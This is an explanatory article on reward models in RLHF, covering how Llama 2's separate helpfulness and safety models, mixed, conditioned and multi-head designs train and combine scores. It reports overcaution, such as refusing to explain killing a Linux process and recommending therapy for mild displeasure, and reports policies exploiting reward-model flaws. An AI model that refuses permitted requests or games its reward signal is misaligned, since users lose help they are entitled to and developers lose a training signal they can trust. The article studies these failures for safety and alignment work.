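# Separate helpfulness and safety reward models and how their scores are combined

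## How reward scores train an assistant, and why helpfulness and safety conflict

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns a language model into an assistant. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would choose. The reward model reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number as a score. The assistant then trains on these scores.

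Developers want that number to reflect both usefulness to the user and freedom from harm, but these goals conflict on some requests. Some developers therefore train separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and need a rule to combine the two scores into one training signal. The best documented case is Llama 2, a family of language models that Meta released in 2023.

### From text predictor to assistant

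A freshly pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large Llama model prompted with the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and scraps of web pages. OpenAI established the standard three-step remedy with its InstructGPT model in 2022.

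The first is supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to reproduce the answers token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). InstructGPT used roughly 10,000 examples. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta stopped at 27,540 for Llama 2. By then the model's answers were often competitive with those annotators wrote by hand, so it was more useful to have annotators compare answers.

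Those comparisons are the preference data of the second step. For Llama 2, an annotator wrote a prompt, received answers from two model variants, chose the better one and rated how much better it was. Meta gathered about 1.4 million such comparisons. To make a reward model from them, a developer usually takes a copy of the language model and replaces the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number. Training then adjusts this network to score the answers annotators chose higher than the ones they rejected.

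In the third step, the language model writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The language model being trained is usually called the policy because it is in effect a rule for choosing answers. The practical purpose of the reward model is that no human has to read the individual answers at this stage.

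Current training recipes have more than these three stages. Lambert describes a growing share of computing power going to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics, where a program can replace the reward model. Developers still rely on learned scores to judge whether an answer is tactful or dangerous, because a program can't check those qualities in the same way.

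### The pairwise loss and its missing zero

The usual way to train a reward model goes back to the Bradley–Terry model of preference. It assumes that each answer has a score r, and that the probability of an annotator choosing one answer over another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A gap of zero gives a probability of one half. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigns to the annotator's actual choice:

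loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the chosen answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The gap is 1.5, so the probability σ(1.5) is about 0.82 and the loss is about 0.20. If the reward model swapped the two scores, the gap would be −1.5, the probability 0.18 and the loss 1.70. Training pushes the gap up with a strength equal to one minus the probability, which is 0.18 in the first case and 0.82 in the second. Pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin therefore barely change it.

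Adding 10 to both scores gives 12.0 and 10.5, but the gap is still 1.5 and the loss is still 0.20. The same holds for any constant c, because (r_chosen + c) − (r_rejected + c) = r_chosen − r_rejected. The data therefore do not determine where zero should be on the reward model's scale. A score of 2.0 means only that the answer should beat one with a score of 0.5 about 82% of the time, not that the answer is good.

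The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt. The loss therefore allows a reward model to score a good answer to one question −3 and a poor answer to another +2. In practice, the problem seems less severe. Touvron and colleagues asked three annotators to grade single answers on a seven-point scale and found that the reward models' scores tracked the grades well, despite the pairwise training. That is reassuring about one pair of models, but the loss does not guarantee the same result for others.

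### How training uses the score

If the policy simply chased the highest score, it would find the reward model's mistakes. Lambert describes the typical course of such a run: the score keeps climbing while the real quality of the answers peaks and then declines. The policy may drift toward long, confident answers that are no more useful, or repeat rare tokens that happen to raise the score. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point. The policy is trained to maximize

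average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Trainers estimate it by sampling answers from the policy and averaging log(p_policy / p_start), where p_policy and p_start are the probabilities that the policy and the starting model give each answer. If the policy is 1,000 times as likely as the starting model to give an answer, that logarithm is about 6.9. With β = 0.01, which Meta used for its two smaller Llama 2 chat models, the deduction is about 0.07. Meta used β = 0.005 for the larger ones.

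The scale of the reward matters here because β multiplies the other term but not the reward. Doubling every score has the same effect on this objective as halving β. Adding a constant to every score does not change which policy scores best.

The penalty is less widely used than it was, and according to Lambert, many developers of reasoning models have dropped it entirely. The danger it guards against remains when rewards are learned. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a final reinforcement learning stage of 1,700 steps that used reward models for general requests only in the last 400, because longer training on them risked teaching the assistant to exploit their flaws.

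Two algorithms recur in this literature. The first, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains an extra network, the value function, to predict how much reward the policy can expect. The advantage is the reward an answer earned minus that prediction. PPO makes the answer's tokens more likely when the advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative. It also limits each update. In Llama 2's training, once a token's probability had moved more than 20% in the desired direction, PPO stopped pushing it further until the next batch.

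Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without the value function. It samples several answers to the same prompt, 16 in DeepSeek-R1's case, and computes each answer's advantage from the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Four answers with rewards 0, 0, 2 and 2 have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, so their advantages are −1, −1, 1 and 1. Rewards of 10, 10, 12 and 12 give the same advantages, and so do 0, 0, 20 and 20. GRPO therefore removes both the zero point and the scale of the scores within each prompt. Its standard form also applies the KL penalty as a separate term in the loss, outside this calculation.

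Rejection sampling, or best-of-K selection, is simpler than either. The policy writes K answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer fine-tunes the policy on the highest-scoring answer as if a person had written it, so only the order of the scores matters. Lambert says K is usually 10 to 30 or more. Meta used only this method for the first four rounds of Llama 2's reinforcement learning, then added PPO on top. It sampled only from its largest model and trained the smaller ones on that model's best answers. A reward model can also rank answers when the assistant is in use, without changing the policy. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists this as a third role, beside selecting data and training the policy.

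The lack of a fixed zero point doesn't matter in PPO, GRPO or best-of-K selection as long as one reward model scores every answer to a prompt. PPO's value function learns any constant added to the scores, GRPO subtracts it, and best-of-K selection is unaffected by it. The zero point does matter when a developer compares a score with a fixed threshold, or uses one reward model to score some of the answers to a prompt and a second model to score the rest.

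### Where the two aims part

Meta defined helpfulness as how well an answer fulfills the user's request and provides the information asked for, and safety as whether the answer follows the company's safety guidelines. The two do not conflict on most requests. For example, advice on avoiding eye strain can do well on both. They conflict when the request itself is harmful.

Touvron and colleagues illustrate this conflict with a request for a scam email asking for $10,000. An early version of the chat model wrote a fluent message from a traveler who had supposedly been robbed. The later version refused and suggested honest ways to communicate online. By their definitions, the email rates high on helpfulness, because it does exactly what the user wanted, and low on safety. The refusal is safe but does not fulfill the request.

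They reported no scores for that pair, but they did for a milder request, in which a user wants "spicy" jokes for a comedy roast. Several versions of the model, each trained with a larger share of Meta's safety data than the last, answered the request, and both of Meta's reward models scored the answers from 0 to 1.

| Safety data used | What the answer does | Safety score | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
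| 1% | Insulting jokes, brief caution | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| 10% | Insulting joke, longer caution | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| 25% | Objects, then offers gentler jokes | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| 50% | Refuses, suggests other kinds of humor | 0.94 | 0.41 |
| 100% | Refuses, suggests other kinds of humor | 0.93 | 0.38 |

Training on the helpfulness score alone would reinforce the insults, and training on the safety score alone would reinforce a refusal. The answer in the middle row is probably the one most people would want from an assistant, but it doesn't have the highest score on either scale, so it can rank first only under a rule that uses both scores.

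The scores are further apart for more serious requests. An explanation of how organizers set up a Ponzi scheme received 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety, while a refusal to help a car dealer cheat customers received 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety. Meta picked these examples to illustrate the tension, so they don't show how common it is. The Ponzi answer reads much like an encyclopedia entry and ends with a warning that such schemes are illegal. Its low safety score may be due as much to the topic as to any danger in the text, and a policy that trains on scores like this will learn to avoid such topics.

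An assistant can therefore fail by being harmful or by being unhelpful, and each failure needs its own measure. The harmful-answer rate is the share of answers, on a stated set of prompts, that judges find to break a safety standard. In Meta's main test, human raters used a five-point scale to grade answers to about 2,000 prompts written to provoke bad behavior. An answer that was no help at all could still earn the middle grade, which counts as no violation, so a model that refused everything would have a harmful-answer rate of zero.

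The second measure, false refusal, detects that model. A false refusal is a refusal of a legitimate request because of a mistaken safety concern, so declining a video call because the model cannot make one does not count. Lambert recalls a notorious example from 2023, in which a user asked how to kill a Linux process (stop a running program) and the assistant declined to help harm "Linux processes or any other living being". Such refusals have since become less common. Lambert cautions against blaming RLHF itself, because the developer's data guidelines and the instructions given to the model in use also contributed.

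### The choices in a two-model pipeline

A developer who wants to keep both failures low has a series of decisions to make, and each one limits those after it.

1. Whether to separate the signals at all. Meta did so because a single reward model can struggle to do well on both, but one model that receives the relevant standard as part of its input is an alternative.
2. What labels to collect. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness model on pairs and its safety model on single answers marked safe or unsafe. Labels of the second kind give the score a border between safe and unsafe, which pairs alone do not.
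3. Which prompts each model scores. Both can score everything, or the developer can send each prompt to one of them.
4. How to make the scores comparable, given that two separately trained models share neither a zero nor a scale.
5. How to combine them. In Llama 2 the safety score replaced the helpfulness score on flagged prompts and whenever it was very low. Other developers add the two, multiply them, or maximize helpfulness subject to a limit on harm.
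6. Which prompts to test the result on. Openly harmful requests reveal harmful answers, while false refusals show up mostly on harmless requests that look dangerous, such as one for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", which is a candy.

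## Choosing between one reward model, a conditioned one and two

Developers have four main ways to build the reward signal. They can train one model on helpfulness and safety preferences together, which gives one score. They can give one network several outputs, called heads, that each produce a separate score. They can keep a single output and specify in the input which standard to apply, which is called a conditioned reward model. Or they can train two separate models, as Meta did for Llama 2.

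Researchers usually compare reward models by their accuracy on preference pairs held back from training. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model scores the annotator's chosen answer higher, so random guessing would give 50%.

### One model trained on mixed preferences

Anthropic used a single reward model for both helpfulness and safety in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The researchers collected two sets of comparisons. In one task, crowdworkers asked an assistant for help and picked the more helpful of two answers. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful behavior and picked the more harmful answer, and the researchers then trained the reward model to score the other answer higher.

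One experiment measured the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness by training reward models on eleven mixtures of about 42,000 comparisons each, ranging from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data in steps of 10%. Models trained on only one kind of data had an accuracy far below 50% on the other kind. Random guessing would give about 50%, so these models systematically favored the responses that annotators had rejected. For example, when a user asks for help with a bank robbery, a model trained only on helpfulness data will tend to prefer a detailed plan, while annotators prefer a refusal.

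Mixing the data largely solved this, especially for larger models. Bai and colleagues tested seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. When they raised the weight on the loss for harmlessness pairs from 1 to 10, the smallest model's accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% and the largest model's by only 1.5%. They suggest that a mixed model may in effect first classify the request and then score the answer by the matching standard, and that larger models are better at telling harmful requests from reasonable ones. Large models also learned to judge summaries from a third dataset without losing accuracy on the other two, so mixing tasks is not a problem in itself, and the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness is unusual.

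The assistants that Anthropic trained with the mixed reward model were helpful and much less harmful than those trained only for helpfulness. But many early policies trained by reinforcement learning gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question, for example recommending therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. The reward model's accuracy figures had not revealed this weakness. When the researchers split the scores by type of prompt, they found that the policy's harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range seen in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores were still in the ordinary range. The researchers attribute this to refusing being much easier to learn than being useful.

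A developer who uses a single score will not see such an imbalance without splitting the prompts in this way. Separate reward models would have revealed it sooner but probably would not have fixed it. Bai and colleagues attribute part of the problem to having workers pick the more harmful answer, which made it hard for models to learn better responses than refusal, such as explaining why a request is harmful.

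Anthropic's next project, *Constitutional AI* (2022), again trained comparison models on both kinds of human feedback. Its main method kept the human helpfulness labels but replaced the human harmlessness labels with labels from a language model. According to Zhong and colleagues, it then trained one reward model on the combined labels. A developer can therefore collect the two kinds of labels in different ways and still train a single model on them.

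### Llama 2's case for two models

Touvron and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding as their reason for separating the models. They argue that two models make the task easier, because a single model has to learn which answer is better and also distinguish adversarial prompts from safe ones. They also wanted to give annotators specific guidelines for each aim. That is a good reason to collect the data separately, but Anthropic also collected its data separately and trained one model.

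Their results on four test sets were:

| Test set | Safety model | Helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Meta safety | 64.5% | 62.8% |
| Meta helpfulness | 56.2% | 63.2% |
| Anthropic harmlessness | 74.7% | 71.0% |
| Anthropic helpfulness | 55.4% | 72.0% |

Each model did best on its own subject, but on Meta's tests the safety model trailed by 7.0 points on helpfulness, while the helpfulness model trailed by only 1.7 points on safety. The training data probably explain much of the difference. The helpfulness model was trained on a broad mixture that included Meta's safety comparisons, whereas only about 10% of the safety model's data concerned helpfulness. The helpfulness model was therefore already close to the single mixed model that Meta had decided against, and it nearly matched the safety model on safety.

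Separation accounts for only part of the 1.7 points. Touvron and colleagues also added a term to the safety model's loss that trains it to distinguish safe answers from unsafe ones, which raised its accuracy from 63.7% to 64.5%. A developer could add a similar term when training a single model.

The averages understate the safety model's advantage in clear cases, because many of the test pairs were near ties, on which both models did little better than guessing. On safety pairs where the annotator had rated the chosen answer "significantly better", the safety model was right 94.3% of the time and the helpfulness model 89.9%. The safety model made a little over half as many errors (5.7% against 10.1%). Touvron and colleagues consider accuracy on such distinct pairs the most important for improving the assistant. This gap is a better argument for a dedicated safety model than the overall averages.

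Meta's published reward-model results establish that specialized data produce a specialized model, but not that separation itself helps. Showing that would have required a third model, trained on all the data with the same care, which the results don't include. They do include outside models such as GPT-4, which picked the preferred answer in 58.6% of the helpfulness pairs and 58.1% of the safety pairs. But GPT-4 was not trained on Meta's comparisons, so its lower scores don't show how well a single model trained on them would have done.

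Touvron and colleagues offer a second kind of evidence, a pair of scatter plots of safety and helpfulness scores for answers from the safety test set. One plot shows the safe answers, some of which score high on safety and low on helpfulness, such as the refusal to help a dishonest car dealer. The other shows the unsafe answers, some of which score low on safety and high on helpfulness, such as the explanation of Ponzi schemes. The plots support keeping two scores, because one number can't record both how safe and how helpful such an answer is, but they don't show that the scores must come from two networks.

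A year later, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) described a different arrangement at Meta, with one reward model "covering different capabilities". Meta trained it on all its preference data after filtering out pairs with similar answers. Meta does not explain the change in its description of the reward model. One possible reason is that Meta relied less on the reward model, using it for best-of-K selection and to help filter training data. For the next step, Meta used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the assistant directly on preference pairs, without a reward model's scores. Meta had also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less computing power and worked better. By then, Meta's preference data also covered coding, several languages, reasoning and tool use, and a separate reward model for each would have been cumbersome.

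### A model told which standard to apply

Conditioning is a way to serve many standards with one network. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *InternLM2 Technical Report*, describe a conditioned reward model from Shanghai AI Laboratory and its partners, and present it as an alternative to Llama 2's design. Their objection is that several reward models add to the cost of training and slow it down. The method has five steps:

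1. Collect preference pairs from many fields. InternLM2 used up to 2.4 million, covering dialogue, articles, poetry, summaries, code, mathematics and formatted output.
2. Write a system prompt (an instruction that precedes the conversation) for each kind of preference, and attach it to the pairs of that kind.
3. Start from the fine-tuned assistant, which already follows system prompts, and convert it into a reward model.
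4. Train this model on all the pairs together, with a penalty that keeps scores between −5 and 5. The same answer can now receive different scores under different prompts.
5. During PPO, attach the system prompt for the relevant field to each question and answer before scoring. The policy, the value function and the frozen starting model never see this prompt.

The last step matters because users will not supply the reward model's instructions either, so the policy has to learn how to behave from the user's request alone.

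Cai and colleagues tested the idea by training a 7-billion-parameter reward model on the same mix of fields with and without the system prompts:

| Test set | Without prompts | With prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpfulness (base) | 73.3% | 75.1% |
| Anthropic helpfulness (online) | 64.5% | 67.0% |
| Anthropic harmlessness | 72.5% | 73.2% |
| Summaries | 68.3% | 75.4% |
| Reddit replies | 69.2% | 75.8% |
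| Mathematics | 72.1% | 77.2% |

The prompts helped on every test, but least on harmlessness, where the gain was 0.7 points. The gains were large on summaries, Reddit replies and mathematics. Conditioning seems to help most when the tasks are of different kinds, and there is little evidence that it resolves the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. The model without prompts already did fairly well on both.

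This experiment did not include separate models trained on the same data, so it does not settle whether Llama 2's two reward models are better than one conditioned model. The results can be loosely compared because both teams tested on Anthropic's data. Llama 2's helpfulness model scored 72.0% on helpfulness, and its safety model scored 74.7% on harmlessness. InternLM2's single conditioned model scored 75.1% on the base helpfulness set and 73.2% on harmlessness. The training data and model sizes differ, and the helpfulness test sets may too, so these scores do not prove that the designs are equal, but they make it unlikely that a single model must do badly at one of the two tasks. By contrast, UltraRM-13B, another team's reward model that Cai and colleagues tested, scored 75.0% on helpfulness but 37.0% on harmlessness, the same below-chance pattern that Anthropic had found.

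### A written safety policy as input

InternLM2's system prompts select among standards that the reward model learned in training. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026), from Johns Hopkins University and Meta, introduces a reward model that can accept standards it has never seen. The Configurable Safety Reward Model (CSRM) has 8 billion parameters and reads a conversation, the assistant's last answer and a written safety policy. The policy lists categories such as violence, each with a guideline on what is acceptable. The model returns a score between 0 and 1 for how well the answer complies. A developer who wants another standard can edit the policy instead of training a new model.

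To train it, Jiang and colleagues needed answers whose correct label changes with the policy. Such labels are hard to obtain, so they kept conversations from existing datasets and varied the policies. They used a language model to generate categories that would turn an acceptable answer into a violation, and others that would leave it acceptable. They also generated stricter and more lenient versions of the same guideline, and kept a pair only if, with 95% confidence, the stricter version flagged more than 95% of the answers that the lenient one flagged. In a manual check of 100 such pairs, 85% had the intended order.

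They then tested the CSRM on policies it had not trained on, using the F1 score, which is high only if a model catches most real violations and raises few false alarms. On CoSApien, a set of 200 prompts, the CSRM scored 94.6%, against 86.9% for the best of the other models. On DynaBench its lead was smaller (75.8% against 73.4%), and the runner-up was the ordinary Llama 3.1 model the team had started from. On BeaverTails, a test with familiar safety categories, a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model did better than the CSRM (93.1% against 91.1%). The CSRM's advantage is therefore mainly in adapting to new rules.

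The written policy does not fully control the score. Jiang and colleagues took answers that broke exactly one rule, and the CSRM flagged 84.3% of them under the full policy. When they deleted the rule, the figure fell only to 71.8%. When they replaced the rule with explicit permission, it fell to 13.5%. The score evidently also reflects general criteria for harm learned in training, so a developer who wants to allow something has to permit it explicitly in the policy.

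The team also used the CSRM to train a 7-billion-parameter assistant, Mistral-7B, under five policies for settings such as film production and language learning. A separate model scored helpfulness, and the team multiplied that score by the CSRM's safety score. For comparison, they replaced the CSRM with a safety classifier, LlamaGuard-3, or with the ordinary Llama 3.1 model. They tested each policy with two training methods, and the CSRM had the best combined result for safety and helpfulness in all ten comparisons.

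Under REINFORCE++, a reinforcement learning method that, like GRPO, has no value function, much of that advantage came from helpfulness. With the language-learning policy, for example, the assistant trained with the CSRM averaged 4.71 for helpfulness, compared with 3.04 for the one trained with the ordinary Llama model, but its safety score was lower, at 0.83 compared with 0.93. The ordinary Llama model produced the safer assistant under all five policies. A developer who gives harm more weight than the combined measure does might reasonably prefer the less helpful assistant. Jiang and colleagues did not study whether an assistant could learn to exploit the CSRM during long training.

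Although the CSRM is a conditioned model, the system still has two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Conditioning can therefore be used within a two-model design or instead of one. These experiments compare only safety models, so they don't test whether helpfulness should have its own network.

### Several scores from one network

A multi-head reward model processes the prompt and answer once through a shared network, then computes each score with its own small output layer, so the scores can be inspected separately. Zhong and colleagues note that some of these models score general qualities and use an additional layer to set how much each quality counts for a given task.

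*ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares this design with single-score models, but its heads represent ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination, rather than helpfulness and safety. The researchers had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rate every answer in about 70,000 preference pairs from two public safety datasets under each rule. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict the ten ratings.

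The final reward is a weighted average of the ten. Li and colleagues give less weight to rules with high entropy, which means that the ratings spread widely over the scale:

weight of rule k = e^(−H_k / 2) / sum of the same expression over all rules

Here H_k is the entropy of rule k's ratings. A rule with entropy 1 receives about 1.65 times the weight of a rule with entropy 2. Low-entropy rules get more weight because, across the ten rules, higher entropy went with lower accuracy at predicting human preferences, with a correlation of −0.84 on one dataset and −0.96 on the other.

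They tested the models on the safety part of RewardBench, a public set of preference pairs. Some of its prompts look dangerous but are harmless, and on these the reward model should prefer an answer to a refusal. The table gives results for two starting models:

| Starting model and design | All safety pairs | Harmless prompts that look dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, single score | 82.7% | 60.0% |
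| Llama 3.1 8B, ten heads, equal weights | 85.5% | 70.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ten heads, entropy weights | 88.5% | 72.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, single score | 79.3% | 78.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, ten heads, equal weights | 77.7% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, ten heads, entropy weights | 83.1% | 68.8% |

The heads improved both figures with the first starting model. With the second, equal weights did worse than a single score, and even the entropy weights did worse on harmless prompts. So how the developer combines the heads can matter more than having them. The labels also differed, since the heads learned from a large model's ratings and the single-score models from preference pairs. This is closer to a controlled comparison than Llama 2's or InternLM2's, but it covers only safety, so it cannot show whether a helpfulness head and a safety head in one network would match two separate models.

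### Memory, computing time and upkeep

InternLM2's argument that a single reward model saves resources is sound in principle, but the size of the saving depends on the training method. Its PPO runs held four models of equal size in memory: the policy, the value function, the frozen starting model and the frozen reward model. A second reward model would be a fifth, but because it would also be frozen, it would need far less memory than a model in training. As a rule of thumb, training with the widely used Adam optimizer takes about 16 bytes per parameter, while a frozen model takes 2. For models with 7 billion parameters, the two in training need about 224 gigabytes and the two frozen ones about 28. A second reward model would add 14 gigabytes, or roughly 6%.

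The share is larger in a setup that uses less memory. With GRPO and no frozen starting model, there is only one model in training and one reward model, about 126 gigabytes in all, so the same addition comes to 11%. These estimates leave out the memory for processing the text itself, and they assume that the reward models are as large as the policy, though they don't have to be.

A conditioned reward model needs as many passes over an answer as two separate models do. To produce both a helpfulness score and a safety score, it has to process the answer twice, once under each system prompt. InternLM2 needed only one pass because it applied one prompt to each question, but a two-model system can also send each question to only one of its models. Among designs that return both scores, only the multi-head model produces them in a single pass.

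| Design | Networks to store | Readings for both scores | Usual way to change the safety standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mixed model | One | Not available | Retrain the only model |
| Several heads | One | One | Retrain a head, or the shared network too |
| Conditioned model | One | Two | Retrain the shared model, or edit the policy if it was built for that |
| Two models | Two | Two | Retrain the safety model |

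Keeping two reward models up to date may be a bigger burden than holding both in memory. Touvron and colleagues warn that a reward model can quickly lose accuracy once the policy's answers differ from those the reward model was trained on, so they collected new comparisons every week, in 14 batches. A developer with two models has to update and test both. A shared model needs only one training run, but the developer still has to test it for both helpfulness and safety, because a change meant to improve one can affect the other.

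Cai and colleagues ran three rounds of reinforcement learning, and after each one they looked for tricks the policy had used to raise its score. Adding only 20 to 100 preference pairs that targeted a trick largely stopped the reward model from rewarding it.

### When each design fits

Memory and accuracy don't settle the choice for a developer with only two standards, because the extra memory is modest and none of these studies compared two models with one model trained on the same helpfulness and safety data. It makes sense to run that comparison before building a two-model system, since training a reward model on existing data costs little compared with collecting over a million comparisons. The test should report results on clear-cut safety pairs separately, because Llama 2's safety model had its most useful advantage on those pairs.

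A single reward model trained on both helpfulness and safety data makes the most sense when the developer has settled on a balance between the two and only needs to rank answers, as in best-of-K selection. It works better when the reward model is large, given how sensitive Anthropic's small ones were to the data mixture. The developer should still track results on harmful and ordinary prompts separately, or the policy may start refusing more often without anyone noticing.

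A reward model with several heads suits a developer who has ratings for each answer on every standard and wants to see all the scores with little extra computation. It is less convenient when some answers have only helpfulness labels and others only safety labels, because each example then trains only some of the heads.

A conditioned model becomes more attractive as the number of standards grows. Seven fields would require seven separate models, so InternLM2's cost argument is strong in that case. Conditioning also suits a company that has to apply different safety policies for different customers, provided it trains the model to follow new policies and checks that editing the policy text changes the scores.

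Two separate models are better when the safety standard changes more often than the standard for helpfulness, or when different teams are responsible for each. The developer can then retrain the safety model without changing the helpfulness scores. Separate models are also convenient when the helpfulness and safety labels differ in form, as DeepSeek's do. If the safety policy has to vary, the safety model can itself be a conditioned model.

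## Collecting labels and training the two models

Both reward models need labels. Labels for the safety model are harder to collect, because a preference between two answers does not show whether either one is safe. Meta, Peking University and DeepSeek each handled this problem differently.

### Separate instructions for annotators

Meta gave its Llama 2 annotators different guidelines for helpfulness and safety. For safety, an annotator wrote a prompt meant to provoke an unsafe answer, then picked the safest of the answers. The safety guidelines listed risky topics, such as crime, hateful conduct and unqualified medical or legal advice. They also listed ways of asking, such as role play, false premises, misspellings or a language other than English.

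The guidelines also described a good answer as one that addresses any immediate danger, explains the risks and adds further information where possible, so a bare refusal is not automatically the best choice. Anthropic's workers, by contrast, had picked the more harmful answer.

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) at Peking University had annotators rank the same answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. In one example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. One answer refuses and the other begins a plan. The plan ranks higher for helpfulness because it is more complete and follows the instruction, and the refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. With a single ranking, annotators would have to decide how much each quality counts, and different people would decide differently.

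The team measured this effect on answers from its first round of training. Annotators agreed with one another on 69.0% of helpfulness choices and 66.5% of harmlessness choices, but on only 61.7% of choices when they gave a single overall preference. When the researchers checked samples of the rankings, they approved at least 90% of the separate ones and less than 80% of the combined ones.

The gain in agreement may not be reliable. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the group's larger dataset, which has 361,903 pairs ranked on each quality. Agreement there was 62.4% for helpfulness and 60.9% for harmlessness, about the same as for the single overall preference in the smaller test. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time. Separate rankings still record which response is more helpful and which is more harmless, two judgments that a single preference merges,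 but they don't make close comparisons easy.

Annotators also need training to judge helpfulness and safety separately. Dai and colleagues found that workers could struggle to do this, so they wrote one guide to the harm categories and another to the rankings. About 200 people applied for the work, and the 70 who stayed had to match the researchers' answers at least 90% of the time.

### A safety label on each answer

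Agreement in *BeaverTails* was much higher, at 81.7%, when annotators only had to say whether an answer was safe. This is a good reason to collect safety labels alongside the rankings.

Meta did so during its safety comparisons. The labels divided the pairs into three groups:

| Labels in the pair | Share of Meta's safety data |
|---|---|
| Only the preferred answer is safe | 18% |
| Both answers are safe | 47% |
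| Both answers are unsafe | 35% |

A fourth group would contain pairs in which the annotator preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one. Meta excluded these pairs because it expected people to prefer the safer answer. Many of them were probably mistakes, since the task was to pick the safest answer. Excluding them ensures that the safety model never trains on a preference that contradicts the safety labels. *BeaverTails* prevents the same conflict with a rule that safe answers always rank above unsafe ones for harmlessness.

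The Peking group's label covers the question and answer together. Annotators checked each exchange against 14 categories of harm, such as violence, privacy violations and self-harm, and labeled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. A harmful question followed by a good refusal therefore counts as safe. Ji and colleagues contrast this with moderation tools that score the toxicity of each message separately, which can lead a system to reject a prompt that the assistant could have answered well. *BeaverTails* has 333,963 such labels on 99,734 distinct exchanges, an average of just over three per exchange. About 55% of the labels are "unsafe".

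A safe or unsafe label can't distinguish a rude remark from instructions for mass violence, so the group's later dataset, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), adds three levels of severity. A person can deal with minor harm alone, moderate harm needs government or professional help, and severe harm needs a national or international response. People and AI together labeled the dataset's 265,000 exchanges, using 19 categories. A separate moderation model used the severity levels, but the safety model for reinforcement learning still used only the safe or unsafe label.

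### What Meta put into each model

Meta started both reward models from chat model checkpoints to give them the same knowledge as the assistant. A reward model with less knowledge might score an invented answer highly because it couldn't detect the error. Meta trained each model for a single pass over the data because longer training had led to overfitting in earlier experiments.

The helpfulness model was trained on all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons, plus equal parts sampled from its safety comparisons and from public datasets. The safety model's data was 90% safety comparisons from Meta and harmlessness comparisons from Anthropic, and 10% helpfulness data from Meta and public sources. Meta found the 10% especially useful for ranking two safe answers, probably because such answers often differ mainly in quality, and a model learns little about quality from comparisons of dangerous answers.

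The training mixtures also affect what happens when the safety model misses an unsafe answer. Meta's helpfulness model was trained partly on safety comparisons and tended somewhat to score safe answers higher. The helpfulness model in Safe RLHF was trained only on helpfulness rankings, in which the serial killer's plan ranks above the refusal. It measures usefulness more cleanly but offers no protection if the safety model fails.

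Meta also changed the pairwise loss to use the annotators' ratings of how much better the chosen answer was. The new loss subtracts a margin m from the gap between the scores:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

Meta tested two sets of margins. From "significantly better" down to near ties, the smaller set used 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the larger set used 3, 2, 1 and 0. When the chosen answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one scores 0.5, the loss is 0.20 without a margin. If the annotator rated the chosen answer significantly better, the loss rises to 0.47 with the smaller margin and 1.70 with the larger one, so training keeps pushing the scores apart.

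The margins improved accuracy only slightly. On the helpfulness test set, accuracy for "significantly better" pairs rose from 79.1% to 80.4% with the smaller margins and 80.7% with the larger ones. Overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 63.0% with the smaller margins and 62.9% with the larger ones. The larger margins slightly reduced accuracy on near ties. They also pushed scores toward the two ends of the scale, and Meta warned that PPO can be sensitive to such a change.

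### Why a gate needs more than the right order

The auxiliary term that Meta added to the safety model's loss uses the safe and unsafe labels directly. It raised average accuracy only slightly, but its largest effect was elsewhere:

| Measure on Meta's safety test set | Without the term | With the term |
|---|---|---|
| Correct order, all pairs | 63.7% | 64.5% |
| Correct order, only the preferred answer safe | 93.0% | 94.3% |
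| Correct order, both safe | 56.0% | 56.9% |
| Correct order, both unsafe | 59.5% | 59.9% |
| Unsafe answers that score below 0.5 | 73.0% | 90.4% |

The last row shows recall, the share of unsafe answers that the model catches at a given threshold. A gate depends on recall because it compares each answer's safety score with a fixed threshold and counts the helpfulness score only if the answer passes. Suppose two unsafe answers score 0.8 and 0.6, and the first is less harmful. The model has ranked them correctly, but a gate at 0.5 lets both through. The helpfulness model may then give them high scores, as it did for the explanation of how to set up a Ponzi scheme.

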